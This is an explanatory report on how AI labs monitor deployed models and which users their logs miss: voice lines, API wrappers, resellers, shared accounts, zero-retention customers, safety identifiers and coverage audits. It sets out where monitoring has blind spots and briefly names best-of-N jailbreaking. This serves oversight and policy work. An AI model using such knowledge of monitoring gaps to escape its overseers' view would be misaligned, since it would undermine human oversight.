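# Detecting AI harms among users whom labs can barely observe

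## What labs see after release and who stands between them and users

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system after people have begun to use it. AI labs, the companies that train large language models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, test models before release and monitor them afterwards, mostly by analysing accounts and conversations on their own services. Many people instead reach these models by calling a voice line from a basic phone, writing to an assistant inside a messaging app, borrowing a relative's login or buying access from a reseller. A lab may process every word these people send without knowing that they are separate people, let alone whether an answer harmed one of them.

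### One question, two routes

When someone in the United States signs in to ChatGPT and asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, OpenAI knows a fair amount about them. Its *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the name, contact details and date of birth on the account, the prompts (which show the language of the question) and any uploaded files, the IP address, device, country and approximate location, the dates and times of access, and any feedback on an answer. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, a model also estimates whether the account belongs to someone under 18, using the age of the account, the times of day when the person is active, patterns of use over time and the person's stated age. If the same user asks about swollen ankles a week later, the new question arrives under the same account, and a reviewer could in principle read the two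 together, unless the user has deleted the earlier conversation.

People can also ask ChatGPT questions from a phone with no internet connection. *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande, 2025) describes one such service in Zambia, run by the social enterprise Viamo. It uses interactive voice response (IVR), a telephone system that callers operate by speech or keypad. The caller dials a short code, picks a language (only English in the pilot) and asks a question aloud. Software converts the recording to text and discards questions it classifies as harmful or sensitive. The rest go to ChatGPT, and a speech engine reads the answer aloud.

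OpenAI receives text under Viamo's name through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which another company's software sends requests to a model. The request need not include anything about the caller. Viamo holds the caller's age and sex, as given on the first call, though Deshpande warns that phone sharing may have skewed even those. OpenAI has no account history from which to estimate an age. It receives the question as transcribed English, whatever language the caller speaks at home, and if the software mishears the name of a medicine, OpenAI's record shows a clear question that the caller didn't ask. OpenAI never receives the questions that the filter discarded. Viamo collects feedback on the answers and builds profiles of people who call again. A second call about swollen ankles looks to OpenAI like any other request from Viamo, unless Viamo attaches a safety identifier,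 a stable code that stands for one end user.

People with basic phones can sometimes reach a lab without going through a third party. Anyone with a US or Canadian number can call OpenAI's 1-800-ChatGPT without an account. OpenAI answers these calls itself but has no account details to attach to them.

Telemetry is the data that a service records automatically about its use, such as account, time, device, conversation text and feedback clicks. An intermediary is any organisation between the lab and the user, such as an app maker, a phone operator, a charity or a cloud platform. Viamo is one, and so is MTN, the mobile network that carries the Zambian calls and has to count them because its customers get ten free each month. A wrapper is a product that passes users' messages to another company's model and returns the answers. Many wrappers are apps with a text box, but users reach Viamo's by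 phone. At least three companies therefore hold telemetry about one Zambian caller, and none of them necessarily holds all of it.

### From log to action

A lab usually monitors use by logging it, classifying it automatically, aggregating the results, having people review them and then taking some action. The order can vary, since a classifier can trigger an action before anyone reviews the case.

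After release, labs look for harmful use in logs of their traffic. According to *Your data*, OpenAI's guide for developers, its API logs may contain prompts, answers and the results of automated checks, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default. Labs search the traffic with classifiers, which are programs that assign text to categories. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes using versions of Claude that are prompted or trained to recognise particular kinds of policy violation during a conversation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also describes blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known ones. OpenAI takes reports from users and outsiders as well.

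Some patterns are visible only across many conversations. Anthropic groups conversations into broad topic clusters to see what people use Claude for. To catch harms such as automated influence operations, it summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. Human reviewers examine what these systems flag. The lab can then add instructions that steer the model's reply, stop the reply altogether, warn the account holder or close the account. OpenAI allows account holders to appeal.

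An intermediary affects some of these steps more than others. A classifier works on text, so it can flag a request for bomb-making instructions whether it comes from the lab's own app or from a phone line, if the transcription is good. Topic clustering also works without names, as long as the lab has the text. Analysis by account suffers much more, because a voice line with thousands of callers looks like one customer asking about HIV, maize pests and school history. The lab's main sanctions also fall on the operator. OpenAI cannot warn a caller it has no means of reaching, and closing the operator's account would cut off everyone else who uses the line.

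### Harm to users and misuse

Misuse is using the system to harm others or to break the provider's rules. Harm to users is injury, loss or distress to the person using the system. The two overlap. For example, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid using its services to promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, so a classifier that looks for rule-breaking can also identify a user in danger.

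Monitoring for rule violations can miss much bad advice. The version of OpenAI's rules in force since 20 November 2026 bars anyone from building or offering AI tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A phone service that gave personal medical advice might break that rule, but the caller would not, because nothing on OpenAI's list forbids asking about a medicine. A wrong statement about a drug interaction reads much like a right one, and neither contains forbidden content for a classifier to flag. To find the error, a monitor would need the correct answer for that patient, which may depend on kidney function or another prescription that the question didn't mention. The injury then happens at home or in a clinic, perhaps weeks later, and no log records it.

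The records of a single harm can be split between a hospital and a lab, as a case from 2025 shows. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a 60-year-old man changed his diet after consulting ChatGPT and, three months later, arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. He had been taking sodium bromide that he bought online, and doctors diagnosed bromism, which is caused by long overexposure to bromide. He had asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet, a question that breaks no rule. The doctors who wrote up the case could not verify his exchange with the chatbot, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*. The hospital therefore made its diagnosis without the transcript, and OpenAI, if it still had the transcript, did not have the diagnosis. When Live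 Science asked about the case, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to terms stating that the company's services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, which address responsibility but don't help anyone detect similar cases.

One case report can't show how common such injuries are, and the link to ChatGPT rests on the patient's own account. Such links are even harder to verify when people reach a model indirectly. A signed-in ChatGPT user can export the chat history and show it to a doctor, while someone who called a voice line has only their memory of what the voice said.

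Labs also look beyond rule-breaking. Anthropic considers physical, psychological and economic harm, among other kinds, when it writes its policies. It has used its topic clusters to inform research on Claude's emotional effects, and it works with the crisis-support organisation ThroughLine on how Claude should respond to people at risk of self-harm. OpenAI can alert a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager if it detects a serious safety concern. These measures help most when a user's words show distress, so they would not have picked out a calm question about table salt.

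### Four routes and their records

Voice lines are one of four common ways users end up out of a lab's sight. The table describes the typical case for each, but individual services differ.

| Route | What the lab holds | What others hold |
|---|---|---|
| Voice line on a basic phone | Transcribed text under the service's API account | The service: caller profile and feedback. The phone company: numbers, call times and charges |
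| Assistant inside a messaging app | Message text under the assistant maker's API account | The assistant maker: chat history and feedback. The messaging company: user account and message times |
| Shared account | Full conversations, devices and times, all under one name | The household, shop or office: who was typing, if anyone remembers |
| Reseller | Requests under the reseller's account, if the reseller really uses the lab's model | The reseller: payment details and possibly every message |

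Shared accounts are unusual because the lab has the whole conversation and there need not be an organisation between it and the users. The lab attributes several people's questions to one person, so a grandmother's question about her medication and her grandson's homework contribute to the same age estimate.

On the other routes, it is hard even to list the intermediaries. OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications in November 2022 and said it would look for violations using automated and manual methods instead. Since 20 November 2026 it has required prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but an application does not need approval merely because it uses those models to power its own features. Resellers therefore have to apply, though those operating in secret are unlikely to do so. A voice line or a health assistant in a messaging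 app generally does not have to apply, so the approval process will not produce a list of the wrappers through which people reach OpenAI's models.

The lab may also keep data only briefly, or not at all. Some business customers have zero data retention (ZDR), which means the lab does not keep their prompts and answers after processing a request. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic requires 30 days' retention from businesses that want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI was testing a way to detect patterns of misuse without keeping the data, but a system designed to detect misuse would still miss the ibuprofen question.

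### What practitioners told NIST

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of people who do this work in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the US standards agency NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. They started from 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories. Their unit at NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One drew 33 people from federal agencies, another 26 invited outside specialists, and the largest 157 people through the NIST AI Consortium. The report puts the number of outside experts at about 200. Staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. Meanwhile, the reading list grew to 87 papers.

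The result is six categories of monitoring:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operational, or whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors, which takes in the quality of outputs and how transparent the system is to people
- security, which covers attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws, standards and guidelines
- large-scale impacts, meaning wide downstream effects on human flourishing.

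Misuse and poor answers thus fall into different categories, and none of the six is specifically about injury to an individual user. Rao and colleagues found that human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, while the reverse was true of security. They suggest that human-factors monitoring may be relatively underexplored. That fits the labs' own accounts of their methods, which emphasize policy violations, though counts of remarks and excerpts are weak evidence of where effort goes.

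The paper describes information sharing with intermediaries as immature. Participants asked what a company should report up or down the supply chain, and under what circumstances. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they disclose, notes that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer, the organisation that offers the model to users, monitors that use or hears about it from customers, and passes the information on. The law can prevent even a willing deployer from sharing activity logs, because they may contain personal data that it cannot share without consent. There is also no agreement on what to do once somebody notices a harm, and each public incident database applies its own criteria.

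Participants also complained of poor visibility into third-party applications. One said of such providers that "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data". These organisations were worried about products they depend on, whereas a lab has difficulty seeing what its customers do with a model. Rao and colleagues list limited insight into who the users are as a separate gap. One participant said the stakes depend on whether the users are children, doctors or people in elder care. Others thought companies could learn more from the telemetry they already have. Participants also named the lack of reliable reference answers as a barrier, and the same lack makes it hard for anyone to spot a wrong reply about a medicine.

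All of this evidence is testimony. Rao and colleagues did not sample traffic, count the users behind intermediaries or compare the harms that labs detect with those that occur. In *New Report*, its announcement of 9 March 2026, NIST describes the main contribution as identifying and organising the challenges and reporting experts' views. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, with some choosing more than one role. This mix matters because a problem that came up often there could still affect few users, and one that mainly affects callers to a voice line might not have come up at all.

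## Working out which users the data leaves out

People at the NIST workshops complained that they often couldn't tell who was using a system, but nobody there counted the users they were missing. A coverage audit is an attempt to count them. Coverage is the share of all users, or of all use, that a given data source captures. An auditor estimates coverage for every route to the model, so that nobody mistakes a rate of harm measured on one route for the rate among all users.

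### Carrying out a coverage audit

The auditor starts by listing the routes, including the lab's own app, and estimating how many people use each. A lab can count the active accounts on its app, an operator such as Viamo can count callers, and a phone company can count the numbers that dialled. The auditor then writes down who logs what on each route and how long they keep it, which can range from no time to years. Finally, the auditor marks each kind of information as observed, partly observed or unobserved.

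The marks depend on who is looking. This table takes the lab's position and describes typical services.

| Route | Number of people | Text of the exchange | Same person over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-in app | Observed | Observed | Observed |
| Shared account | Unobserved | Observed | Unobserved |
| Voice line using the API | Unobserved without safety identifiers | Partly observed, as a filtered transcript | Unobserved without safety identifiers |
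| Messaging assistant using the API | Unobserved without safety identifiers | Observed | Unobserved without safety identifiers |
| API customer with zero data retention | Unobserved | Unobserved after processing | Unobserved |
| Reseller | Unobserved | Partly observed, if the reseller uses the lab's model | Unobserved |

In a column for what happened to the user afterwards, almost every entry would be "unobserved", except where someone comes back and mentions it. Viamo could fill in more of the row for voice lines than the lab can, so an "unobserved" entry in the lab's table is often a reason to ask the operator.

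An auditor who adds up the number of users on each route will double-count people who use more than one. Someone might use ChatGPT at the office and a voice line at home. One participant told Rao and colleagues about not knowing which systems staff were using on personal devices, so a company's employees can also appear in a lab's consumer data.

### What Anthropic's usage studies cover

Labs publish studies of how people use their models, mostly to describe work and habits. Auditors can also use these studies to find out where the data came from.

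Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described *Clio*, Anthropic's system for analysing conversations without staff having to read them. Clio takes a random sample of conversations, and a Claude model answers a set question about each one, such as what the user wanted. The answer is in English and at most two sentences long, and the model has instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Software converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for answers with similar meanings, and a standard algorithm sorts these lists into clusters. A model then writes a title and description for each cluster. Before analysts see the results, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a final automated check removes any description that still contains private information.

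The published results come from Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans. Tamkin and colleagues left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, and customers with zero data retention, so everyone who reached Claude through a wrapper is missing.

Adding API traffic would not be enough to include those people, because Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts. If only the callers to one voice line ask about a certain local remedy, their cluster may contain a single API account, and Clio would drop it. Clio also drops topics that appear in too few conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of summary, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a cluster that is too small to keep. At that threshold, a topic would have to make up at least 0.02% of a sample of 250,000 conversations to be kept. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for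 finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that any behaviour is absent.

Anthropic can see more than it publishes. For safety investigations, it switches off Clio's minimum cluster sizes, can trace results to individual accounts, and runs Clio on some of the API traffic it handles directly. Only a few authorised staff see those results. An auditor inside Anthropic could therefore mark that API traffic as partly observed, but an outsider with only the paper would have to mark it as unobserved.

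Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The conversations again came from consumer plans, and according to Anthropic's appendix to the announcement, the pilot used no Team, Enterprise or API data. After outside testers at Imperial College London tried and failed to identify users from the results, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. This will protect users better but make small groups harder to see.

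According to the appendix, if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where there is hardly anything to criticise. Cluster titles tend to describe the worst conversations in the cluster, so a cluster of legal guidance can be titled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic advises against using the clusters to make strong claims about how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead. Mistakes are also hard to catch because nobody can check a cluster against the conversations in it.

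The Anthropic Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude for work, has wider coverage. Its March report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), sampled one million conversations from Claude.ai and Anthropic's own API. The sample left out requests made through other companies' cloud platforms, where Claude also runs. The June report (Anthropic, 2026) replaced week-long samples with continuous sampling and covered chat, Anthropic's own API and two products for longer tasks, Cowork and Claude Code.

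A voice line could be in the Index's API sample, but nobody could tell from the results how many callers it had, because records in API data do not correspond to people. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small requests, which the Index labels as separate tasks, so one programmer can produce many records.

Anthropic's later study *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), published in November, analyses about 207,000 research sessions, again from consumer plans according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

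### What OpenAI's usage studies cover

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of ChatGPT. It covers the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. According to OpenAI, the analysis drew on 1.5 million conversations at a time when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. The sample excludes users under 18, business and enterprise plans, and API traffic, which is not part of the consumer product.

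Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT grew faster in lower-income countries, so the consumer data includes more than rich countries. But it counts only people who use ChatGPT itself, so it leaves out a caller in Zambia whose question reaches the same model through Viamo.

The study also offers little help with judging whether answers were good. According to a critique on the blog Thoughtful Technologist, the researchers checked their automated classifiers against only 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. Human raters agreed moderately on a conversation's topic (kappa of 0.46) and hardly at all on its quality (kappa of 0.13), where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people can't agree on which exchanges went well, a classifier trained to imitate them won't reliably count those that went badly.

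OpenAI's later release is much narrower. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers.

| Study | Who is in the data | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues, 2024 | Claude.ai Free and Pro | Team, Enterprise, API and zero-retention customers |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Claude.ai and first-party API | Users of Claude on other companies' clouds; people who had stopped using it |
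| Anthropic, June 2026 | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code and first-party API | Users of Claude on other companies' clouds |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Free, Pro and Max | Team, Enterprise and API customers |
| Chatterji and colleagues, 2025 | Adults on ChatGPT's consumer plans | Under-18s; business, enterprise and API users |
| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | 1,819 academic scientists | Everyone else |

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

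Usage studies describe what people do with a model. OpenAI has also estimated how many of its users may be in serious trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October 2025, gives these figures for users active in a given week:

- 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent
- 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania
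- 0.15% show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

The Decoder applied the percentages to a total of about 800 million weekly users, which gives about 1.2 million people a week for suicidal planning, 1.2 million for emotional attachment and 560,000 for psychosis or mania. Some people fall into more than one group.

These figures cover ChatGPT users, not people who reach OpenAI's models through the API. They are weekly shares, so they don't measure what proportion of users go through such a crisis in a year. They also count signs of distress whatever the cause, so they include someone who arrives with suicidal thoughts and gets a helpful answer but leave out a case like the bromide poisoning.

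OpenAI warns that such rare conditions are hard to measure. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users really show signs of suicidal planning. A detector that finds 80% of them will flag 120. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, it will add about 100 people, and the measured rate will be 0.22% instead of 0.15%. OpenAI does not give its detector's error rates. It says the estimates may change materially as its methods and users change, and that later measurements may not be comparable. Anyone who quotes the estimates should therefore give their date.

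The figures are also hard to compare with data from another route. OpenAI can count weekly users because ChatGPT has accounts, but on a voice line without safety identifiers it can count only messages. OpenAI reports that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. That rate includes implicit indicators, while the rate for users counts only explicit ones, so neither can be converted into the other.

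### Putting bounds on the overall rate

An auditor who knows the rate among observed users, and roughly how many users are unobserved, can work out the range in which the overall rate must lie:

overall rate = observed share × observed rate + unobserved share × unknown rate

In a hypothetical case, a lab observes 80% of a model's users and finds signs of a certain harm in 0.15% of them. Nobody has measured the rate among the other 20%, but an auditor has reason to think it is between 0 and 1.5%, or up to ten times the observed rate.

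- Lowest: 0.8 × 0.15% + 0.2 × 0% = 0.12%
- Highest: 0.8 × 0.15% + 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.12% + 0.30% = 0.42%

Among a million users, that is between 1,200 and 4,200 people. The observed group contributes 1,200 either way.

More data from the app would make the estimate for observed users more precise but leave the overall rate almost as uncertain as before. If the lab analysed a million observed users instead of 10,000, the sampling error in the 0.15% would shrink by a factor of ten. The range would still be 0.30 percentage points wide, because its width is the unobserved share multiplied by the spread of the unknown rate (0.2 × 1.5 percentage points), and neither depends on the size of the app sample.

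A little information about the missing users narrows the range much more. If a field study showed that their rate was at most 0.5%, the range would shrink to between 0.12% and 0.22%. Or suppose an operator shared enough data to measure half of the missing users, and their rate was 0.4%. The lowest possible overall rate would rise from 0.12% to 0.16%. The users still missing, 10% of all users, could add at most 0.15 percentage points, so the range would be 0.16% to 0.31%.

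Both inputs need justifying. The 1.5% ceiling is an assumption, and without a ceiling the unknown rate could in principle be 100%, which would put the upper bound above 20%. The 80% is an estimate too. If the unobserved share could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the range widens to roughly 0.11% to 0.56%, so the auditor has to estimate the number of users on each route. One NIST participant called recording the uncertainty in monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

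### Whether missing users resemble observed ones

If the missing users are just like the observed ones, their rate is also 0.15%, and the range for the overall rate narrows to that single figure. Anyone who quotes a figure from an app as the rate for "AI users" makes this assumption, usually without saying so. The usage studies can't test it directly because they contain only observed users, but they do show whether outcomes and needs vary with the characteristics that separate the two groups.

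Users' needs vary with language. Tamkin and colleagues compared 2.3 million conversations and found that people writing in Japanese or Chinese were more likely to discuss elder care. Clio sorted conversations by topic almost equally well in 15 languages, with accuracy ranging from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. But Claude wrote the test conversations, and none were in Swahili, Hausa or Bemba, which is widely spoken in Zambia. The test also did not cover speech that software had transcribed incorrectly.

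The March Economic Index suggests that auditors could make their sample less representative if they try to correct for differences between countries by giving more weight to users from places where few are observed. Anthropic found that early adopters with technical tasks still dominate in poorer countries where few people have adopted Claude. If an auditor gave Zambian users of Claude.ai more weight, a software developer might end up representing a farmer who uses a voice line.

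Experience also matters. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task. Anthropic could not observe people who had tried Claude and given up. Unsuccessful conversations are usually harmless, but the gap is a reason to expect trouble if the missing users are mostly beginners.

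The June report compares the years of education needed to understand users' prompts and Claude's replies. On average, the replies required about one more year. Part of that gap may reflect style, since people type short, informal prompts and Claude answers in polished prose. Nobody tested whether users understood the replies. The extra year could be harder for a person with little schooling, and a caller has to follow the answer by ear.

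The data covers some age groups poorly. The ChatGPT study left out minors, so it provides little evidence about a 14-year-old using a parent's phone. People aged 18 to 25 made up 46% of its sample with a known age, and it has limited data on the elderly. OpenAI does not break down its estimates of distress by age.

The evidence is thinnest on access to other help. In the pilot with outside researchers, the Stanford group found that over half of the Claude conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. People usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it word for word, which gives them a chance to notice an error. A caller who hears a dose read aloud and has no clinic nearby has fewer chances to notice one. This is a plausible reason to expect more harm among such callers, but none of these studies compared people who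 had access to other help with people who didn't.

Surveys and interviews have so far reached much the same population. For the June report, Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to usage data, after dropping people with fewer than five sessions. About 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, and only 12% of the linked sample were women. Anthropic's automated interviewer is available to Free, Pro and Max users but not through the API.

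Most of these differences point towards a higher rate of harm among the missing users, but there is also a good case for a lower rate on some routes. A general app will discuss anything at any length, while a narrow service can restrict itself to a few subjects, use answers that local clinicians have checked and pass difficult cases to a nurse. Viamo's filter is one such restriction. Short, metered calls also leave less room for emotional attachment and for the long conversations that OpenAI says are particularly challenging for its safeguards.

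Supervision has to be real to have this effect. A filter that drops a question about suicide keeps the model from giving a bad answer, but it may leave the user with no answer. OpenAI's October 2025 changes included reminders to take breaks and rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models. These are ChatGPT features, so an operator who buys only the model may have to build equivalents.

The auditor should therefore set separate limits for each route instead of a single ceiling for everyone who is missing. In the invented case, suppose that a quarter of the unobserved users (5% of all users) call a health line where nurses review the answers, and that a field study finds that their rate is at most 0.1%. The other unobserved users, 15% of the total, keep the ceiling of 1.5%. The upper bound then falls from 0.42% to 0.12% + 0.005% + 0.225% = 0.35%, and almost all of the remaining uncertainty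 comes from the routes that nobody has studied.

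## Monitoring through API customers and cloud platforms

When a business builds on a lab's model, the lab learns only what the business sends it about the users, and a cloud platform may also stand between the two companies.

### From a patient's phone to the model

Suppose a clinic chain gives patients an app with a built-in assistant, and one of them asks it about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. The app's developer uses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 through Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that runs other companies' models. The developer also uses a gateway, which offers many companies' models through one connection and makes it easy to switch between them.

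| Company | Can it read the question? | How long does it keep it? | What can it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic and its developer | Yes, next to any patient records the app can open | As long as the law and their own rules allow | Call the patient, correct the answer, close the account |
| Gateway | Yes, as the message passes through | Depends on its contract | Refuse the request or send it to another model |
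| AWS | Its software can, and its reviewers may | Up to 30 days | Email the developer, suspend access |
| Anthropic | Not from AWS's stored copy | It receives no copy to keep | Set conditions for using the model, and stop some answers with automatic classifiers |

Only the clinic can call the patient, and it may also have the kidney results needed to judge whether the answer was safe.

The table would look different if the developer had bought access directly from Anthropic, because Anthropic would then hold the text itself for 30 days. It would also do so if the developer had used Claude Platform on AWS, which is a separate product. An auditor who hears that a company "uses Claude on AWS" has to ask which of the two AWS products it means.

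### OpenAI's safety identifiers

A customer that attaches safety identifiers to its requests should use the same code each time a user returns. OpenAI advises customers to make the code by hashing an email address or an internal user ID. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length. The same address always produces the same string, so OpenAI can link a user's requests without learning the address. The customer can still identify the user by hashing its own list of users and looking for a match.

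The operator of a voice line has to be more careful, because there are so few possible phone numbers that anyone holding the codes could hash every number and identify the callers. Adding a secret value to each number before hashing it prevents this.

OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but does not require them. For people who have not logged in, OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* suggests sending a session ID, which identifies a single visit. A person who asks about ibuprofen today and swollen ankles next week would then look like two people to OpenAI.

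The codes do not carry over between OpenAI's APIs or between sessions. If patients can type to the clinic's assistant through one API and talk to it through another, the developer must attach the same code for a given patient in both APIs, and again in each new spoken session. Otherwise OpenAI cannot connect what a patient typed with what the same patient said.

OpenAI uses the codes to sanction individual users. If it suspects a violation, it may run more checks before showing an answer that would normally appear word by word. If the request fails those checks, the user gets no answer. When OpenAI is highly confident that someone has broken its rules, it blocks that person's code from its models. It currently cannot unblock individual codes. It expects the customer to stop the blocked person from opening a new account.

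If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model, which can also cut off users who didn't make those requests.

Customers can route notices about a particular code to their own support staff. According to OpenAI's *Safety*, the technical reference for these notices, each one is either a warning or a deactivation, and the reason field can be empty. So a clinic could learn that OpenAI had blocked a patient but not why.

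OpenAI's stated use of these powers is narrow. It says it may currently restrict or block hashed codes linked to risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, and that the criteria may change. A patient who receives bad advice about ibuprofen does not meet those criteria. OpenAI also cannot alert a parent, as it can in ChatGPT, because it cannot identify whom to contact from a hashed code.

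### What OpenAI loses when the codes are missing or wrong

Suppose the clinic's app has 2,000 users who send 6,000 messages in a week, and a classifier flags 40 of the messages for suicidal thoughts. If every user has a stable code, OpenAI can count how many people sent those 40 messages and see whether someone's messages are becoming more frequent.

Without codes, the 40 messages could come from between one and 40 people, or 0.05% to 2% of users. OpenAI could calculate these percentages only if the clinic told it how many users the app has. Session codes narrow the range a little. If the flagged messages fall into 28 sessions with one user each, at most 28 people sent them.

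Sending one code for everybody is worse than sending none, because it makes all the users look like a single person who writes 6,000 messages a week. If one patient's request leads to a block, all 2,000 patients lose the assistant. The developer could restore it by changing the code, but that would also readmit the person OpenAI meant to block. A developer could also create a new code for every message, which would make the same traffic look like 6,000 users who each wrote once.

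### Equivalents at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's equivalent is a field called metadata.user_id. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, developers using its commercial gateway provide a single code per user, which the gateway copies into Anthropic's field for Claude models and into safety_identifier for OpenAI's models and those served by Meta. If one company's service fails and the gateway tries another, the gateway sends the code with the request.

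Google's models are not on Vercel's list of recipients. Google may accept such codes from direct customers, but if a developer switches from Claude to Gemini through this gateway, Google may no longer be able to tell the developer's users apart.

Gateways can also cut a code short. Vercel's does this after 64 characters in one of the request formats it accepts. A plain hash usually fits, but if a developer puts a long company name and department in front of each hash, many users could end up with the same code.

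When Claude runs on Bedrock, Vercel sends the code there too. AWS does not share stored prompts and answers with Anthropic, so it is better placed than Anthropic to connect a patient's two questions.

### Default logs and zero data retention

Connecting a patient's second question with the first requires a record of the first. OpenAI logs API traffic for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can opt out in two ways. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and answers out of the logs that OpenAI searches for abuse, apart from rare cases involving images and files, but lets the customer use features that store conversations. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) also keeps them out of the logs, and switches off storage in OpenAI's main text APIs. Customers who choose either option become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies, and for any moderation and reporting that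 the law requires.

To store data in India, Japan or any other region outside the United States, a customer must have OpenAI's approval for these controls. For India, OpenAI requires either Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR. A health app that stores its data there to satisfy local rules will therefore be largely missing from OpenAI's ordinary logs, however many people use it.

Some gaps exist even without an opt-out. OpenAI does not keep audio sent to its transcription API for use in abuse monitoring. If a voice service uses that API and the name of a medicine is transcribed incorrectly, OpenAI staff cannot listen to the recording afterward.

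An injury can also take longer than the thirty-day retention period to appear. The man with bromide poisoning went to hospital three months after he changed his diet. If he had used an app built on the API, OpenAI would normally have deleted its standard log of the conversation about two months before his diagnosis.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) by default on its most capable models, which it calls covered models. It now requires prompts to these models and their answers to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers the models, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, the latest being Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, added on 9 November. Customers can still use other Claude models with ZDR.

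Anthropic's reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. Espionage and data extortion can also consist of many steps that each look harmless.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for instance after an automatic flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires longer storage.

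Many business customers objected, especially in regulated industries. After consulting more than 100 of them, Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of that data and sends any flags to the customer's staff, with no need for review by Anthropic employees. Customers can choose customer-owned storage, their own keys and fully automated review separately.

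Anthropic is introducing EFS in phases that began in autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable models with ZDR, but only for their own internal business applications. Some products built on Claude may also pass the option on to their business customers. The clinic might therefore get the exemption for a tool that summarises notes for its doctors, but normally not for the patients' assistant.

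The 30-day rule probably adds little coverage of the users who are hardest to observe. It does not apply to models cheaper than Fable, and a charity that runs a phone line has good reason to choose one of those.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI accepted that dangerous patterns can span many requests but proposed a different remedy. On 19 August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find such patterns without letting OpenAI staff read the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two arrangements. Either the text stays on servers that the customer controls, or OpenAI stores it encrypted and only the customer has the keys.

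Under both arrangements, software examines related requests together. If it detects a risk, OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can act on that limited information. The customer can investigate using its own records and, if it wants to appeal, can choose to send OpenAI some of the text. However, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even under ZDR.

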